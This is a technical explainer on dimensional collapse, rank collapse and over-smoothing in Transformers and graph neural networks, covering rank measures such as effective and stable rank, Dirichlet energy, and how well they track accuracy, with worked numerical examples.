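# Dimensional Collapse in Deep Networks and Its Link to Over-smoothing in Transformers and Graph Neural Networks

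## Feature matrices, rank and the two kinds of collapse

Dimensional collapse is the loss of usable directions in the numbers a neural network computes. Each layer of a deep network turns every item (a word, an image, a node in a graph) into a list of numbers called the item's feature vector. A layer that produces 512 numbers per item has 512 dimensions. Under dimensional collapse, different items still get different vectors, but all the vectors lie in or near a space with far fewer dimensions, leaving the other directions almost unused.

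Researchers have found dimensional collapse in image models that learn without labels, in Transformers (the architecture behind today's language models) and in graph neural networks, which compute on nodes and the edges between them. In Transformers and graph networks, it is closely related to another problem of depth called over-smoothing, in which the features of different nodes or tokens (words or pieces of words) grow more alike as averaging layers are added. How closely the two problems are related depends a good deal on definitions, and the literature has several conflicting ones.

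### The cloud of points behind a feature matrix

The feature matrix $X$ has one row for each of $n$ items and one column for each of $d$ feature dimensions. Each row is an item's feature vector, which is also a point in $d$-dimensional space, so the matrix describes a cloud of $n$ points. When $d = 3$, the cloud might be shaped like a ball, a pancake or a needle.

Singular values measure that shape. Each is a non-negative number that describes how strongly the matrix extends along one of its independent directions. If the cloud is centered on the origin, a ball has three singular values of similar size, a pancake has two large ones and one near zero, and a needle has one large one and two near zero. The rank of the matrix is the number of nonzero singular values.

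The exact rank is a poor guide in practice, because a three-dimensional cloud of points that is only a millionth of a unit thick in one direction still has rank three. It is more useful to count the singular values that have a meaningful size. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) acknowledges in a footnote that "rank collapse" may not be the best name for tokens moving towards their average, since the rank can stay full however close they get.

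The position of the cloud matters too. Singular values measure extension from the origin, so a perfectly round ball far from the origin has one huge singular value, along the direction of the ball's centre. Subtracting the average row removes this effect. Jing, Vincent and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Dimensional Collapse in Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning*, do this by working with the covariance matrix

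$$C = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(z_i-\bar z)(z_i-\bar z)^\top,$$

where $z_i$ is the feature vector of image $i$ and $\bar z$ is the average over all $N$ images. Singular values of $C$ near zero mark the collapsed directions.

In complete collapse, every row of the feature matrix is the same vector. In dimensional collapse the rows differ, but they lie in or near a subspace much smaller than the feature space. Four points in a plane are enough to show the difference:

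| Four points | Singular values after subtracting the average | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 2), (2, 2), (2, 2), (2, 2) | 0 and 0 | complete collapse |
| (1, 1), (2, 2), (3, 3), (4, 4) | 3.16 and 0 | dimensional collapse |
| (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1), (−1, −1) | 2 and 2 | no collapse |

The points on the line are all different, and both columns vary by the same substantial amount. But the second column is a copy of the first, so the two dimensions hold only one dimension's worth of information. Without the subtraction, the matrix for the repeated point has rank one, just like the matrix for the line, which is one reason the field's terms get confused.

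Hua, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *On Feature Decorrelation in Self-Supervised Learning*, produced all three clouds in a real network. They trained it to give matching outputs for two distorted copies of the same picture, and limited it to two output dimensions so that they could plot the result. With no safeguard, the network mapped every picture to a single point. This satisfies the training objective but is nearly useless, and a linear classifier on the learned features reached 28.56% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes. Standardising the variance of each output dimension spread the points out, but only along a line, and accuracy rose to 69.52%. Also removing the correlation between the two dimensions spread the points across the plane and raised accuracy to 72.45%.

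With 128 output dimensions, the corresponding accuracies were 35.44%, 70.85% and 84.41%. Most of the gain came from preventing the features from collapsing to a single point. Leaving the dimensions correlated lowered accuracy by more than 13 percentage points, compared with about 3 in two dimensions. A decorrelating layer may also help training in other ways, so the gap does not isolate the effect of the lost dimensions.

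### What the rows stand for

The rows of a feature matrix represent different things in different fields. In work on Transformers, they usually represent the tokens of one text; in work on graphs, the nodes of one graph; and in work on self-supervised learning, the images of a whole dataset. Collapse in one of these sets of features does not imply collapse in another.

Suppose a network gives every token of one text the vector $a$ and every token of another text the vector $b$. The tokens within each text have collapsed completely, but $a$ and $b$ can be arbitrarily far apart, so a classifier that sorts whole texts may still work well. Conversely, if every text contains the same varied set of token vectors, the tokens within each text differ but all the texts have the same average vector.

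*On the Token Collapse Phenomenon in Textual Graph Soft Prompting* (2026) measures collapse in systems that feed a graph to a language model. A graph network first encodes the graph, and a projection then turns the encoding into an artificial token for the language model. Across inputs, the encodings had cosine similarities between 0.423 and 0.693 (a value of 1 means the same direction), while the projected tokens had similarities between 0.985 and 0.998. Over-smoothing of the nodes inside each graph is therefore not enough to explain the collapse, because the encodings of different graphs were still distinct and became nearly identical only after the projection.

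The choices of rows are not wholly independent either. *Layer by Layer* (2025) relates the diversity of tokens within a prompt to the diversity of prompts across a dataset. Diversity across the dataset can grow faster when the tokens within every prompt are highly varied than when they are compressed. This is a tendency under stated conditions, and it is not enough to infer one kind of collapse from the other.

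### The operations that change a feature matrix

Transformers and graph networks are both built from a few operations. The important distinction is whether an operation treats rows separately or mixes them.

A feedforward block treats them separately:

$$F(X) = \sigma(XW_1)\,W_2.$$

Here $W_1$ and $W_2$ are learned weight matrices, and $\sigma$ is an activation function, a simple non-linear function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Multiplying on the right recombines the columns. Identical input rows produce identical output rows, so a feedforward block cannot undo complete collapse.

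A graph convolution adds a matrix on the left:

$$X' = \sigma(\hat A X W), \qquad \hat A = \tilde D^{-1/2}(A+I)\,\tilde D^{-1/2}.$$

The adjacency matrix $A$ has a one for every pair of connected nodes, adding $I$ connects each node to itself, and $\tilde D$ holds the degree $d_i$ of each node $i$, counting the added self-connection. For neighbours $i$ and $j$, the entry of $\hat A$ is $1/\sqrt{d_i d_j}$. Each new row is thus a weighted sum of the features of a node and its neighbours, which the weight matrix $W$ then recombines.

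*Deeper Insights into Graph Convolutional Networks for Semi-Supervised Learning* (Li, Han and Wu, 2018) points out that a graph convolution differs from an ordinary layer only in the matrix on the left. That matrix mixes each node's features with those of its neighbours, and this mixing is why graph convolutional networks work. On Cora, a network of citations between scientific papers, with 20 labelled papers per class, two ordinary layers reached 55.9% accuracy and two graph convolutions reached 79.8%.

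Self-attention, the central operation of a Transformer, also has a matrix on the left:

$$\mathrm{Att}(X) = P\,XW_V, \qquad P = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{XW_Q\,(XW_K)^\top}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right).$$

The learned matrices $W_Q$ and $W_K$ give each token two vectors of length $d_k$, a query and a key. The dot product of one token's query with another's key is the score for that pair. Softmax exponentiates the scores and divides each row by its total, so every row of $P$ contains positive weights that sum to one. For example, scores of 0, 0 and 0.69 become weights of about 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5. Each token receives the weighted average of all the tokens' value vectors, which are the rows of $XW_V$. Most language models also apply a causal mask, which sets the weights on later tokens to zero.

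A skip connection adds a layer's input back to its output:

$$X' = X + F(X).$$

The network adds each row's features from the previous layer to the output of the layer $F$. Some networks add the initial features instead.

Normalisation layers shift and rescale features. For the entry in row $i$ and column $j$, batch normalisation computes

$$y_{ij} = \gamma_j\,\frac{x_{ij}-\mu_j}{\sqrt{\sigma_j^2+\epsilon}} + \beta_j,$$

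where $\mu_j$ and $\sigma_j^2$ are the mean and variance of column $j$ over the batch, $\gamma_j$ and $\beta_j$ are learned, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Because it treats each column separately, it can restore variance and still leave the columns copies of one another, as in the line that Hua and colleagues plotted. Layer normalisation takes the mean and variance along a row:

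$$y_{ij} = \gamma_j\,\frac{x_{ij}-\mu_i}{\sqrt{\sigma_i^2+\epsilon}} + \beta_j.$$

The normalization acts on each token separately. In a Transformer block, Post-Norm applies it after the skip connection, as $\mathrm{Norm}(X+F(X))$, while Pre-Norm applies it to the input of the branch $F$, as $X+F(\mathrm{Norm}(X))$. Modern Transformers mostly use Pre-Norm.

### Attention as averaging over a graph

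Attention resembles graph convolution because its matrix $P$ is the normalised adjacency matrix of a graph. The nodes are the tokens of a text, and each token is connected to every token, including itself. The edge from token $i$ to token $j$ has weight $\exp(q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_k})$, where $q_i$ is the query of token $i$ and $k_j$ is the key of token $j$. The degree of token $i$ is the sum of the weights on its outgoing edges. Dividing each of those weights by the degree normalises the adjacency matrix and gives the softmax formula for $P$. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2023) use this correspondence in *ContraNorm* to treat Transformers and graph neural networks together. Joshi (2025), in *Transformers are Graph Neural Networks*, extends it to the whole Transformer layer and notes that, conversely, a graph attention network is a Transformer whose tokens may attend only to their neighbours.

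Transformers and graph neural networks both contain a step of the form $\hat A X W$, in which an aggregation matrix $\hat A$ mixes the rows and a weight matrix $W$ recombines the columns. *A Survey on Over-smoothing and Over-squashing* (Arroyo, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) calls the attention matrix a learned adjacency matrix and traces over-smoothing and rank collapse to this shared mixing step. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (Lee, 2025) compares repeated mixing to stirring dabs of paint, which first swirl and then blend into one colour.

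The correspondence has limits. A graph convolution uses the same matrix $\hat A$, determined by the graph, at every layer. A Transformer recomputes its attention matrix from the current features at each layer, and it normally sums the outputs of several attention heads, each with its own matrix. A theorem about one fixed matrix therefore does not automatically apply to Transformers. *All Routes Lead to Collapse* (2026) therefore treats graph smoothing and learned attention as separate routes to low rank, and uses a control to distinguish them.

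### How the three lines of work met

Li and colleagues introduced the term over-smoothing in 2018. They showed that repeated averaging on a connected graph, with no weights or activations in between, drives all nodes to the same features. With the symmetric normalisation above, the features instead become proportional to the square root of each node's degree.

*Attention is not all you need* (Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas, 2021) found a counterpart in Transformers. Without skip connections or feedforward blocks, the output of attention layers converges to a rank-one matrix with identical rows, which became known as rank collapse. In the same year, Hua and colleagues named dimensional collapse in self-supervised learning. Jing and colleagues then found it in contrastive learning, even though the training objective pushes different images apart and would be expected to keep every dimension in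 use. In their experiment on the large image collection ImageNet, several of the 128 singular values dropped to zero.

Later authors stretched these terms in different directions. Roth (2025), in *Towards Understanding and Avoiding Limitations of Convolutions on Graphs*, gives probably the tidiest arrangement. A network shows rank collapse if there are rank-one matrices $Y^{(k)}$ such that

$$\lim_{k\to\infty}\left\|\frac{X^{(k)}}{\|X^{(k)}\|_F}-Y^{(k)}\right\|_F = 0,$$

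where $X^{(k)}$ is the feature matrix after layer $k$ and $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. Over-smoothing is then the special case in which each column of $Y^{(k)}$ is constant across nodes or proportional to the square root of their degree.

Without the division by overall size, features that shrink to zero look perfectly smooth, whatever the relative sizes of their entries along the way. Roth and Liebig (2023), in *Rank Collapse Causes Over-Smoothing and Over-Correlation in Graph Neural Networks*, found that a disagreement about where graph features converge came from experiments in which the features were shrinking to zero.

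Roth's definition also shows where the concepts overlap. In a rank-one matrix, every row is a multiple of one vector. The collapse is complete if the multiples are equal, but if they vary, the nodes still differ and lie on a single line, which is the most extreme form of dimensional collapse. In milder forms, the rank stays well above one. *On the Role of Hidden States of Modern Hopfield Network in Transformer* (2025) reports such a case in practical Transformers, where many tokens align perfectly with one another while others do not, and calls it partial rank collapse.

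Guo and colleagues connected the three lines of research in 2023. They argued that researchers studying over-smoothing had been looking for complete collapse and missing dimensional collapse. They found that most singular values of the features in the last block of BERT, a 12-layer language model, were close to zero. They took both the diagnosis and the idea for a remedy from self-supervised learning. The remedy is a normalisation layer that pushes features apart.

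With the borrowing, the rows came to represent the tokens of a text or the nodes of a graph instead of the images of a dataset. The borrowing also grouped together phenomena that can have different causes. Averaging layers can make rows alike even in an untrained network with random weights, whereas the collapse Jing and colleagues analysed develops as training changes the weights.

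## How variance, similarity and effective rank diagnose collapse

A diagnostic for collapse reduces a feature matrix to one number. Variance, cosine similarity and Dirichlet energy measure how far apart the rows are, so they respond to complete collapse. Stable rank and effective rank measure how many directions the rows span, so they respond to dimensional collapse as well. The same network can therefore look healthy on one measure and badly collapsed on another.

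### Distances between rows

Variance around the mean is the average squared distance of the rows from their average $\bar x$:

$$V(X)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\|x_i-\bar x\|^2.$$

Variance is zero when all rows are identical, and it has no upper limit. It measures the total spread of the cloud but not its shape. The four points on a line in the earlier table have a variance of 2.5, while the four corners of the square have a variance of 2, so the collapsed cloud scores higher. Variance also depends on scale. Halving every feature divides it by four, although the next layer could undo the change by doubling its weights.

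Token similarity removes the dependence on scale. It is the share of the matrix's squared size that lies in the component common to all tokens:

$$\frac{n\|\bar x\|^2}{\|X\|_F^2}=1-\frac{n\,V(X)}{\|X\|_F^2}.$$

It runs from 0 to 1 and is just as insensitive to shape as variance is.

Mean cosine similarity compares the directions of the rows, pair by pair:

$$\frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}\frac{x_i\cdot x_j}{\|x_i\|\,\|x_j\|}.$$

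The cosine similarity of a single pair of vectors ranges from −1 to 1, but the mean over all pairs of $n$ vectors cannot go below $-1/(n-1)$, because three or more vectors cannot all point opposite to one another.

Four points at +2, −2, +1 and −1 on one axis have a mean cosine similarity of −1/3, because two of the six pairs point the same way and have similarity 1, while the other four point in opposite directions and have similarity −1. This is the lowest mean possible for four vectors, even though these four lie on one line and their matrix has rank one. The square also has a mean of −1/3, so mean cosine similarity cannot distinguish the two clouds.

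| Four points in a plane | Variance | Mean cosine similarity | Stable rank | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all at (2, 2) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| +2, −2, +1, −1 on one axis | 2.5 | −0.33 | 1 | 1 |
| square with corners (±1, ±1) | 2 | −0.33 | 2 | 2 |
| the square, shrunk 1,000-fold | 0.000002 | −0.33 | 2 | 2 |
| the square, moved 10 units along one axis | 2 | 0.99 | 1.01 | 1.35 |

Researchers who work on graphs mostly use Dirichlet energy, which compares neighbours only:

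$$E(X)=\sum_{i\sim j}\big\|u_i^{-1}x_i-u_j^{-1}x_j\big\|^2.$$

The sum runs over all pairs of nodes $i\sim j$ that share an edge, counting each pair once. The numbers $u_i$ correct for node degree. They all equal 1 when each node takes a plain average of its neighbours, and $u_i=\sqrt{d_i}$ under the symmetric normalisation. The energy is at least zero, has no upper limit, and grows with the square of the features' scale.

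The energy ignores pairs of nodes that share no edge, so it can be low even when useful differences remain. For example, a graph might have two groups of 50 nodes, with every pair inside a group connected and a single edge between the groups. If one group has the feature +1 and the other −1, only the edge between the groups contributes, and the energy (with every $u_i=1$) is 4. If each node instead has +1 or −1 at random, about half of the 2,451 edges join different values, and the energy is about 4,900. The variance is about 1 in both cases. A classifier could tell the groups apart perfectly with the low-energy features, but would do no better than chance with the high-energy ones.

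Guan and Shi (2025), in *Measuring Over-smoothing beyond Dirichlet energy*, place variance and Dirichlet energy in one family. They split the features into patterns that range from smooth to rough over the graph. If $C_k$ is the amount of pattern $k$ and $\alpha_k$ its roughness, member $m$ of the family is proportional to

$$\sum_k \alpha_k^{m}\,C_k^2,$$

leaving out the constant pattern. Variance is the case $m=0$, and Dirichlet energy is the case $m=1$. Higher members give still more weight to rough patterns. On a connected graph, each member is at most a constant multiple of any other, so all of them reach zero together. This equivalence is of limited help for a network with ten layers, since the constant can be very large. In the graph with two groups, the pattern that separates them has a roughness close to zero.

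### Directions in use

Stable rank and effective rank replace the count of nonzero singular values with a continuous quantity. Neither changes when all the features grow or shrink by the same factor. With singular values $\sigma_1\ge\sigma_2\ge\dots$, they are

$$\mathrm{srank}(X)=\frac{\sum_k\sigma_k^2}{\sigma_1^2},\qquad \mathrm{erank}(X)=\exp\Big(-\sum_k p_k\log p_k\Big),\qquad p_k=\frac{\sigma_k}{\sum_j\sigma_j}.$$

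*An Introduction to Matrix Concentration Inequalities* (2015) bounds stable rank between 1 and the exact rank. Effective rank has the same range. It equals 1 when only one singular value is nonzero and equals the exact rank when all nonzero singular values are equal.

Stable rank and effective rank can differ considerably between the extremes. Suppose the singular values are 10, 1, 1 and 1. The stable rank is (100 + 1 + 1 + 1)/100 = 1.03. The effective rank uses each value's share of the sum, which gives 10/13, 1/13, 1/13 and 1/13. The entropy of these shares is 0.79, and its exponential is about 2.2. The three small directions add very little to the stable rank because it squares the singular values, but they still contribute substantially to the effective rank.

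Papers use these names inconsistently. *The low-rank hypothesis of complex systems* (2022) gives "numerical rank" as another name for stable rank. *Stable Rank and Intrinsic Dimension of Real and Complex Matrices* (2024) notes that stable rank is also called "effective rank" and "numerical rank", but treats numerical rank as a separate quantity that takes more computation to estimate. In *Are We Measuring Oversmoothing in Graph Neural Networks Correctly?* (2025), Zhang, Higham and colleagues use "numerical rank" for the ratio called stable rank here, and "stable rank" for a different ratio. "Effective rank" also has two versions. *NeuroLens* (2026), which studies recordings of brain activity, computes it from the eigenvalues of a covariance matrix, which are proportional to the squares of the singular values of the centred data.

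The same four singular values give quite different numbers under these formulas:

| Formula | Value for 10, 1, 1, 1 | Name |
|---|---|---|
| $\sum\sigma_k^2/\sigma_1^2$ | 1.03 | stable rank; "numerical rank" in Zhang and colleagues |
| exponential of the entropy of scaled $\sigma_k^2$ | 1.18 | "effective rank" in *NeuroLens* |
| $\sum\sigma_k/\sigma_1$ | 1.30 | "nuclear rank" in *The low-rank hypothesis of complex systems* |
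| $(\sum\sigma_k)^2/\sum\sigma_k^2$ | 1.64 | "stable rank" in Zhang and colleagues |
| exponential of the entropy of scaled $\sigma_k$ | 2.21 | effective rank |

These measures differ more when there is a long tail of small singular values. One singular value of 10 and 500 of 0.1 give a stable rank of 1.05 and an effective rank of roughly 280, although the tail contributes less than 5% of the sum of squared singular values. Computing the entropy from the squares instead would give an effective rank of 1.6. In real data, the input features of some networks that Zhang and colleagues plotted had an effective rank of about 1,084 and a stable rank of 13.6. An effective rank in the hundreds doesn't prove that a network uses hundreds of directions, since a tail of noise would produce the same figure. Values are only comparable if they were computed with the same formula.

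### Similarity and rank in BERT and ViT

Guo and colleagues compared the similarity of attention maps with the similarity of features in two trained 12-layer Transformers. They used BERT on a sentence-similarity task and ViT, which treats image patches as tokens, on CIFAR-10. Earlier work had often monitored the similarity of attention maps, on the reasoning that features grow alike when attention maps do. In both models, the attention maps had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 or more, but the similarity of the features mostly stayed below 0.5, so the first was evidently a poor proxy for the second.

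The effective rank of BERT's features nevertheless fell with depth. Guo and colleagues concluded that the features spanned fewer directions in deeper layers, a loss that feature similarity did not capture. This is consistent with the many near-zero singular values they found in the model's last block.

A cosine similarity of 0.5 is less reassuring than it sounds, though. If all $n$ rows have the same length and their mean cosine similarity is a positive number $c$, then

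$$\mathrm{srank}(X)\le\frac{n}{1+(n-1)c},$$

which is roughly $1/c$ when there are many tokens. At $c=0.5$, the direction of the average token already accounts for half of the squared size, and the stable rank cannot exceed about 2. The bound runs in one direction only. High similarity forces the stable rank down, but low similarity allows any rank, as the four points on one axis show.

Guo and colleagues also define effective rank on the feature matrix without subtracting the average token. The fall in BERT's effective rank could therefore come from a growing component shared by all tokens, from tokens differing along fewer directions, or from both.

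### Which measures follow accuracy

A measure that detects collapse in a toy example may still be a poor guide to whether a trained network works. Zhang and colleagues tested this with graph convolutional networks and graph attention networks that classify nodes in seven datasets. Connected nodes mostly share a class in three of the datasets (Cora, Citeseer and Pubmed) and often do not in another three (Squirrel, Chameleon and Amazon Ratings). The seventh is the large citation network OGB-Arxiv.

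Zhang and colleagues trained a separate network for each of eight depths from 2 to 24 layers, instead of following the layers of one deep network. Each network had 32 hidden dimensions, and they averaged ten training runs per setting. They took each measure at the last hidden layer and correlated its logarithm with accuracy across the depths. They subtracted one from the two rank measures before taking the logarithm, so that complete loss of rank corresponds to zero. Their cosine distance is one minus the cosine similarity, averaged over neighbouring nodes.

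Depth reduced accuracy far more on some datasets than on others. A graph convolutional network with 24 layers kept 27% of the accuracy of a two-layer one on Cora and 86% on Amazon Ratings.

The table's first column gives the average correlations in this main experiment, which used LeakyReLU, an activation that shrinks negative numbers without removing them. For the second column, Zhang and colleagues added an eighth dataset and networks with tanh, which squeezes every number between −1 and 1. For the third, they added components such as biases, normalisation layers or skip connections to graph convolutional networks.

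| Measure | LeakyReLU, seven datasets | LeakyReLU and tanh, eight datasets | With added components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective rank | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.66 |
| Stable rank | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.63 |
| Cosine distance | 0.16 | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| Dirichlet energy | −0.72 | −0.20 | −0.38 |
| Dirichlet energy divided by squared feature size | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.39 |

The correlation between energy and accuracy was −0.72 in the main experiment, so the neighbours' features moved further apart in absolute terms as accuracy dropped. If falling energy explained falling accuracy, the correlation would be positive. Energy can rise while accuracy falls because it depends on the size of the features as well as their shape.

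Suppose each layer multiplies the component that all nodes share by 1.5 and the differences between nodes by 1.2. The energy depends only on the differences, so after 20 layers it has grown almost 1,500-fold. But the shared component has grown faster, so if the two parts started out equal in size, the differences now make up only about 0.013% of the total squared size. A classifier has to tell nodes apart using that small remainder. This happens because the weights enlarge both parts, while averaging shrinks the differences relative to the shared part. For networks without activations, Zhang and colleagues prove that the stable rank tends to one under random weights, even if the features grow without limit.

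Energy can also mislead in the opposite direction, because it also falls when small weights merely shrink the features. According to Zhang and colleagues, most reports of decaying energy come from very deep networks that are untrained or barely trained, where small initial weights drive the decay. Guan and Shi's experiment fits this description, with a measure closely related to Dirichlet energy falling below $10^{-14}$ at 256 untrained layers. Zhang and colleagues also cite 13 papers that took energy-like measures as evidence that a network avoids over-smoothing, but that evidence is weak if energy can rise during collapse.

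Dividing the energy by the size of the features removes the problem of scale, but it raised the average correlation only to 0.40. The energy still measures alignment with one pattern, $u$, that the researcher fixes in advance, and trained features may instead flatten onto a different line or a small subspace. In a toy example, Zhang and colleagues placed 49 of 50 points along one line and a single point off it. Cosine distance and Dirichlet energy did not detect the collapse, while the rank measures did.

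Roth (2024), in *Simplifying the Theory on Over-Smoothing*, proposes a measure that needs no such pattern. The rank-one distance uses the fact that a single row and a single column determine a whole rank-one matrix. It takes the longest column $u$ and the longest row $v$ of the feature matrix, adjusts the sign, and computes

$$\mathrm{ROD}(X)=\left\|\frac{X}{\|X\|}-\frac{uv^\top}{\|uv^\top\|}\right\|.$$

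Roth applied up to 96 untrained layers to a small social network of 34 people, with 50 random initialisations. The rank-one distance went to zero for every architecture in which either of two common versions of Dirichlet energy did, and for two more in which neither did. In the later thesis, Roth measures the difference with the nuclear norm (the sum of the singular values) and recommends using the exact best rank-one approximation where it is feasible to compute. The rank-one distance also misses some severe collapse, such as when features fill only a plane inside a 512-dimensional space, because those features are still far from rank one.

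The advantage of the rank measures over normalised energy and cosine distance also depends on the activation. In graph convolutional networks with tanh on Cora, cosine distance (0.97) and normalised Dirichlet energy (0.94) correlated with accuracy almost as strongly as effective rank did (0.99), possibly in part because tanh bounds the features. In LeakyReLU networks with batch normalisation, plain Dirichlet energy correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.88) than effective rank did (0.60).

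### Correlation and cause

A correlation of −0.72 is strong enough that anyone who expected energy to rise with depth could have used it to predict accuracy fairly well. In *Aggregation Dispersion*, Ed-dib and Aboussalah (2026) extended the experiment to 11 datasets and 14 combinations of architecture and activation, and averaged the absolute values of the correlations. The averages were 0.69 for effective rank, 0.65 for stable rank, 0.63 for Dirichlet energy and 0.62 for cosine distance. The gaps in Zhang and colleagues' averages are probably much larger in good part because energy and cosine distance had the unexpected sign or changed sign between datasets. However, the wider range of architectures also lowered the score of effective rank.

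Ed-dib and Aboussalah's own measure does not involve a trained network at all. They imagine a walker on the graph who at each step either stays put or moves to a random neighbour, each with probability one half. Let $p_v^{(k)}$ be the distribution of the walker's position $k$ steps after starting at node $v$. Aggregation dispersion is the average squared Hellinger distance between these distributions:

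$$\mathcal{D}_k=\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{u,v}H^2\big(p_u^{(k)},p_v^{(k)}\big),\qquad H^2(p,q)=1-\sum_w\sqrt{p(w)\,q(w)}.$$

The measure starts at $1-1/n$ and never increases with $k$. It reaches zero exactly when the $k$-step mixing matrix has rank one, so the starting node no longer matters. Because the measure ignores features and weights, it cannot detect collapse caused by the weights or activations.

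Aggregation dispersion nevertheless had an average absolute correlation of 0.72 with accuracy, which is statistically indistinguishable from that of effective rank. Other quantities that Ed-dib and Aboussalah computed from the graph alone, which mostly track depth, reached up to 0.70. If accuracy falls with depth, almost anything that changes steadily as layers are added will correlate with accuracy. Adding layers also makes a network harder to optimise, so effective rank's correlation with accuracy does not establish that losing rank causes the drop.

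A fairer test compares networks of the same depth on the same graph. Ed-dib and Aboussalah scored how well each measure detects degraded networks, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. Over all 1,231 observations, depth alone scored 0.78, effective rank 0.81 and aggregation dispersion only 0.60. Within groups that shared graph and depth, effective rank scored 0.85. So effective rank carries information beyond depth, and this is considerably better evidence for it than the correlations are.

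A correlation between feature rank and accuracy could still reflect causation in either direction, or failed training may have lowered both. Showing that rank affects accuracy would require changing the rank while leaving the rest of the network alone, which is hard to do. Ed-dib and Aboussalah added aggregation dispersion to the training objective of graph attention networks and found no significant gain in accuracy. The diagnostics didn't help in choosing a depth either, since using two layers worked as well.

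### Offsets, sample sizes and dominant directions

As the shifted square shows, an offset from the origin alone can reduce the stable rank to almost 1. Centring the data by subtracting the average row undoes this, but whether to do so depends on the question. Researchers studying over-smoothing want to measure the growth of a shared component, which centring removes. In work on dimensional collapse, the shared component is usually a nuisance because it hides the shape of the cloud.

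Centring can also make effective rank misleading. Suppose the tokens have nearly merged into one point, and the tiny remaining differences scatter evenly in all directions. After centring, the effective rank is close to its maximum, even though the collapse is almost complete. A centred rank therefore needs to be paired with a measure such as token similarity, computed before centring.

The number of rows also limits rank. A sentence of 20 tokens cannot have features of rank above 20, however many dimensions the model has, so comparing short texts with long ones, or small graphs with large ones, can show differences in rank that the network did not cause. *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (Chun, Canatar and colleagues, 2025) points out that all existing measures of overall dimensionality depend on the numbers of rows and columns. It singles out the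 participation ratio, $(\sum\lambda_k)^2/\sum\lambda_k^2$, where $\lambda_k$ are the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix. For a Gaussian distribution with equal variance in 512 dimensions, this ratio is 512, but a sample of 100 points gives only about 84. The paper derives a corrected estimator and reports that its values stay the same across sample sizes, including for the activations of a large language model. A simpler precaution is to compare equal numbers of rows, as *NeuroLens* does across recording days.

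A single dominant direction can also dominate the result. Stable rank is the most sensitive to this because its denominator depends only on the largest singular value. In the example with singular values of 10, 1, 1 and 1, the three intact smaller directions added just 0.03. Some language models have a few very large activations that could have this effect. A stable rank near one then shows that one direction is very strong, but not whether the others have disappeared.

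### High rank without accuracy

Rank measures don't use labels, so they can be high even when there is nothing to learn. Zhang and colleagues give the extreme example of random features with random labels, which have a high effective rank. In a less artificial case from their experiments, they fed the initial features back in at every layer through a skip connection, and networks with 24 layers were as accurate as networks with two. Because accuracy no longer fell with depth, the collapse measures had little left to explain, and none was a useful guide to accuracy. Effective rank had correlations with accuracy of −0.25 with LeakyReLU and −0.54 with tanh.

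*Exploring Oversmoothing with Householder Matrices* (Karol, 2026) describes a network that fails outright while its rank stays high. The network uses the average over a node's neighbours only to pick a direction, then reflects the node's own feature vector across the plane perpendicular to that direction (a Householder reflection). An activation called GroupSort then sorts each pair of adjacent entries in ascending order. Both steps preserve the length of every feature vector, so repeated averaging cannot shrink the features.

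On Cora, the design reached 76.8% accuracy at 64 layers, but only 6.4% at 128 layers, which is worse than guessing among the seven classes. At that depth, its effective rank was 54.0 out of a possible 64, and its Dirichlet energy was 3,506. Replacing GroupSort with ReLU lowered the effective rank to 25.1 and the energy to 659, but accuracy was 71.9%. Both measures therefore indicated much less collapse in the network that failed than in the one that worked.

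Spreading the features over many directions was not enough to make them usable. Karol tentatively suggests that the long series of reflections and sorting steps scatters the nodes in directions that have little to do with their classes. The difficulty of optimising 128 layers might also explain part of the result, which comes from one dataset and five training runs.

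## How weight matrices, activations and training objectives lose rank

A deep network can lose directions even if it never mixes one row with another. Each weight matrix stretches some directions more than others, activations shrink or delete some of them, and these effects compound with depth. Training often removes directions that the random initial weights had left intact.

### Products of matrices

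The exact rank of a product of matrices cannot exceed the rank of any factor. Once a layer has flattened a direction to zero, no later matrix can bring it back. Exact zeros are rare, though, and the more common loss is gradual. Suppose every layer multiplies one direction by 1 and another by 0.8:

| Layers | Larger singular value | Smaller singular value | Exact rank | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
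| 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 2 | 1.99 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.11 | 2 | 1.37 |
| 20 | 1 | 0.012 | 2 | 1.06 |
| 48 | 1 | 0.00002 | 2 | 1.00 |

Each layer here has only a small effect, but the effects accumulate because every layer favours the same direction. If a second layer instead multiplied the first direction by 0.8 and the second by 1, it would undo the imbalance and return the effective rank to 2, so effective rank, unlike exact rank, can rise again. In a long product of random matrices, the imbalances do not keep cancelling in this way. For two-by-two matrices with independent Gaussian entries, the ratio of the product's larger singular value to its smaller one grows by a factor of about two per matrix.

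### Feature rank and Jacobian rank

The rank of a feature matrix describes how a set of inputs spreads out, while the rank of the Jacobian describes how the network responds to small changes in one input. The Jacobian's entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the rate at which output coordinate $i$ changes with input coordinate $j$. If the Jacobian has rank 3, only three independent kinds of small change to the input affect the output. Backpropagation multiplies the gradient by the Jacobian's transpose, so a low-rank Jacobian also limits the corrections that early layers receive to a few directions.

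For a plain network without skip connections or biases, with each feature vector written as a column $h$, the Jacobian is

$$\frac{\partial h_L}{\partial h_0}=D_LW_L\cdots D_2W_2\,D_1W_1,$$

where the diagonal matrix $D_\ell$ holds the derivatives of the activation at layer $\ell$. The derivative of ReLU is 1 for positive numbers and 0 for negative ones. With random weights, about half of the diagonal is zero, so a single square ReLU layer already halves the rank. Smooth activations such as tanh mostly shrink directions instead of deleting them.

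The Jacobian's rank depends on the input because the derivatives do. *Learning to Compress* (2024) therefore defines local rank as the average of this rank over inputs. *Implicit Bias of Large Depth Networks* (2022) instead takes the maximum over inputs, and notes that the rank of a composition of two functions is at most the smaller of their ranks.

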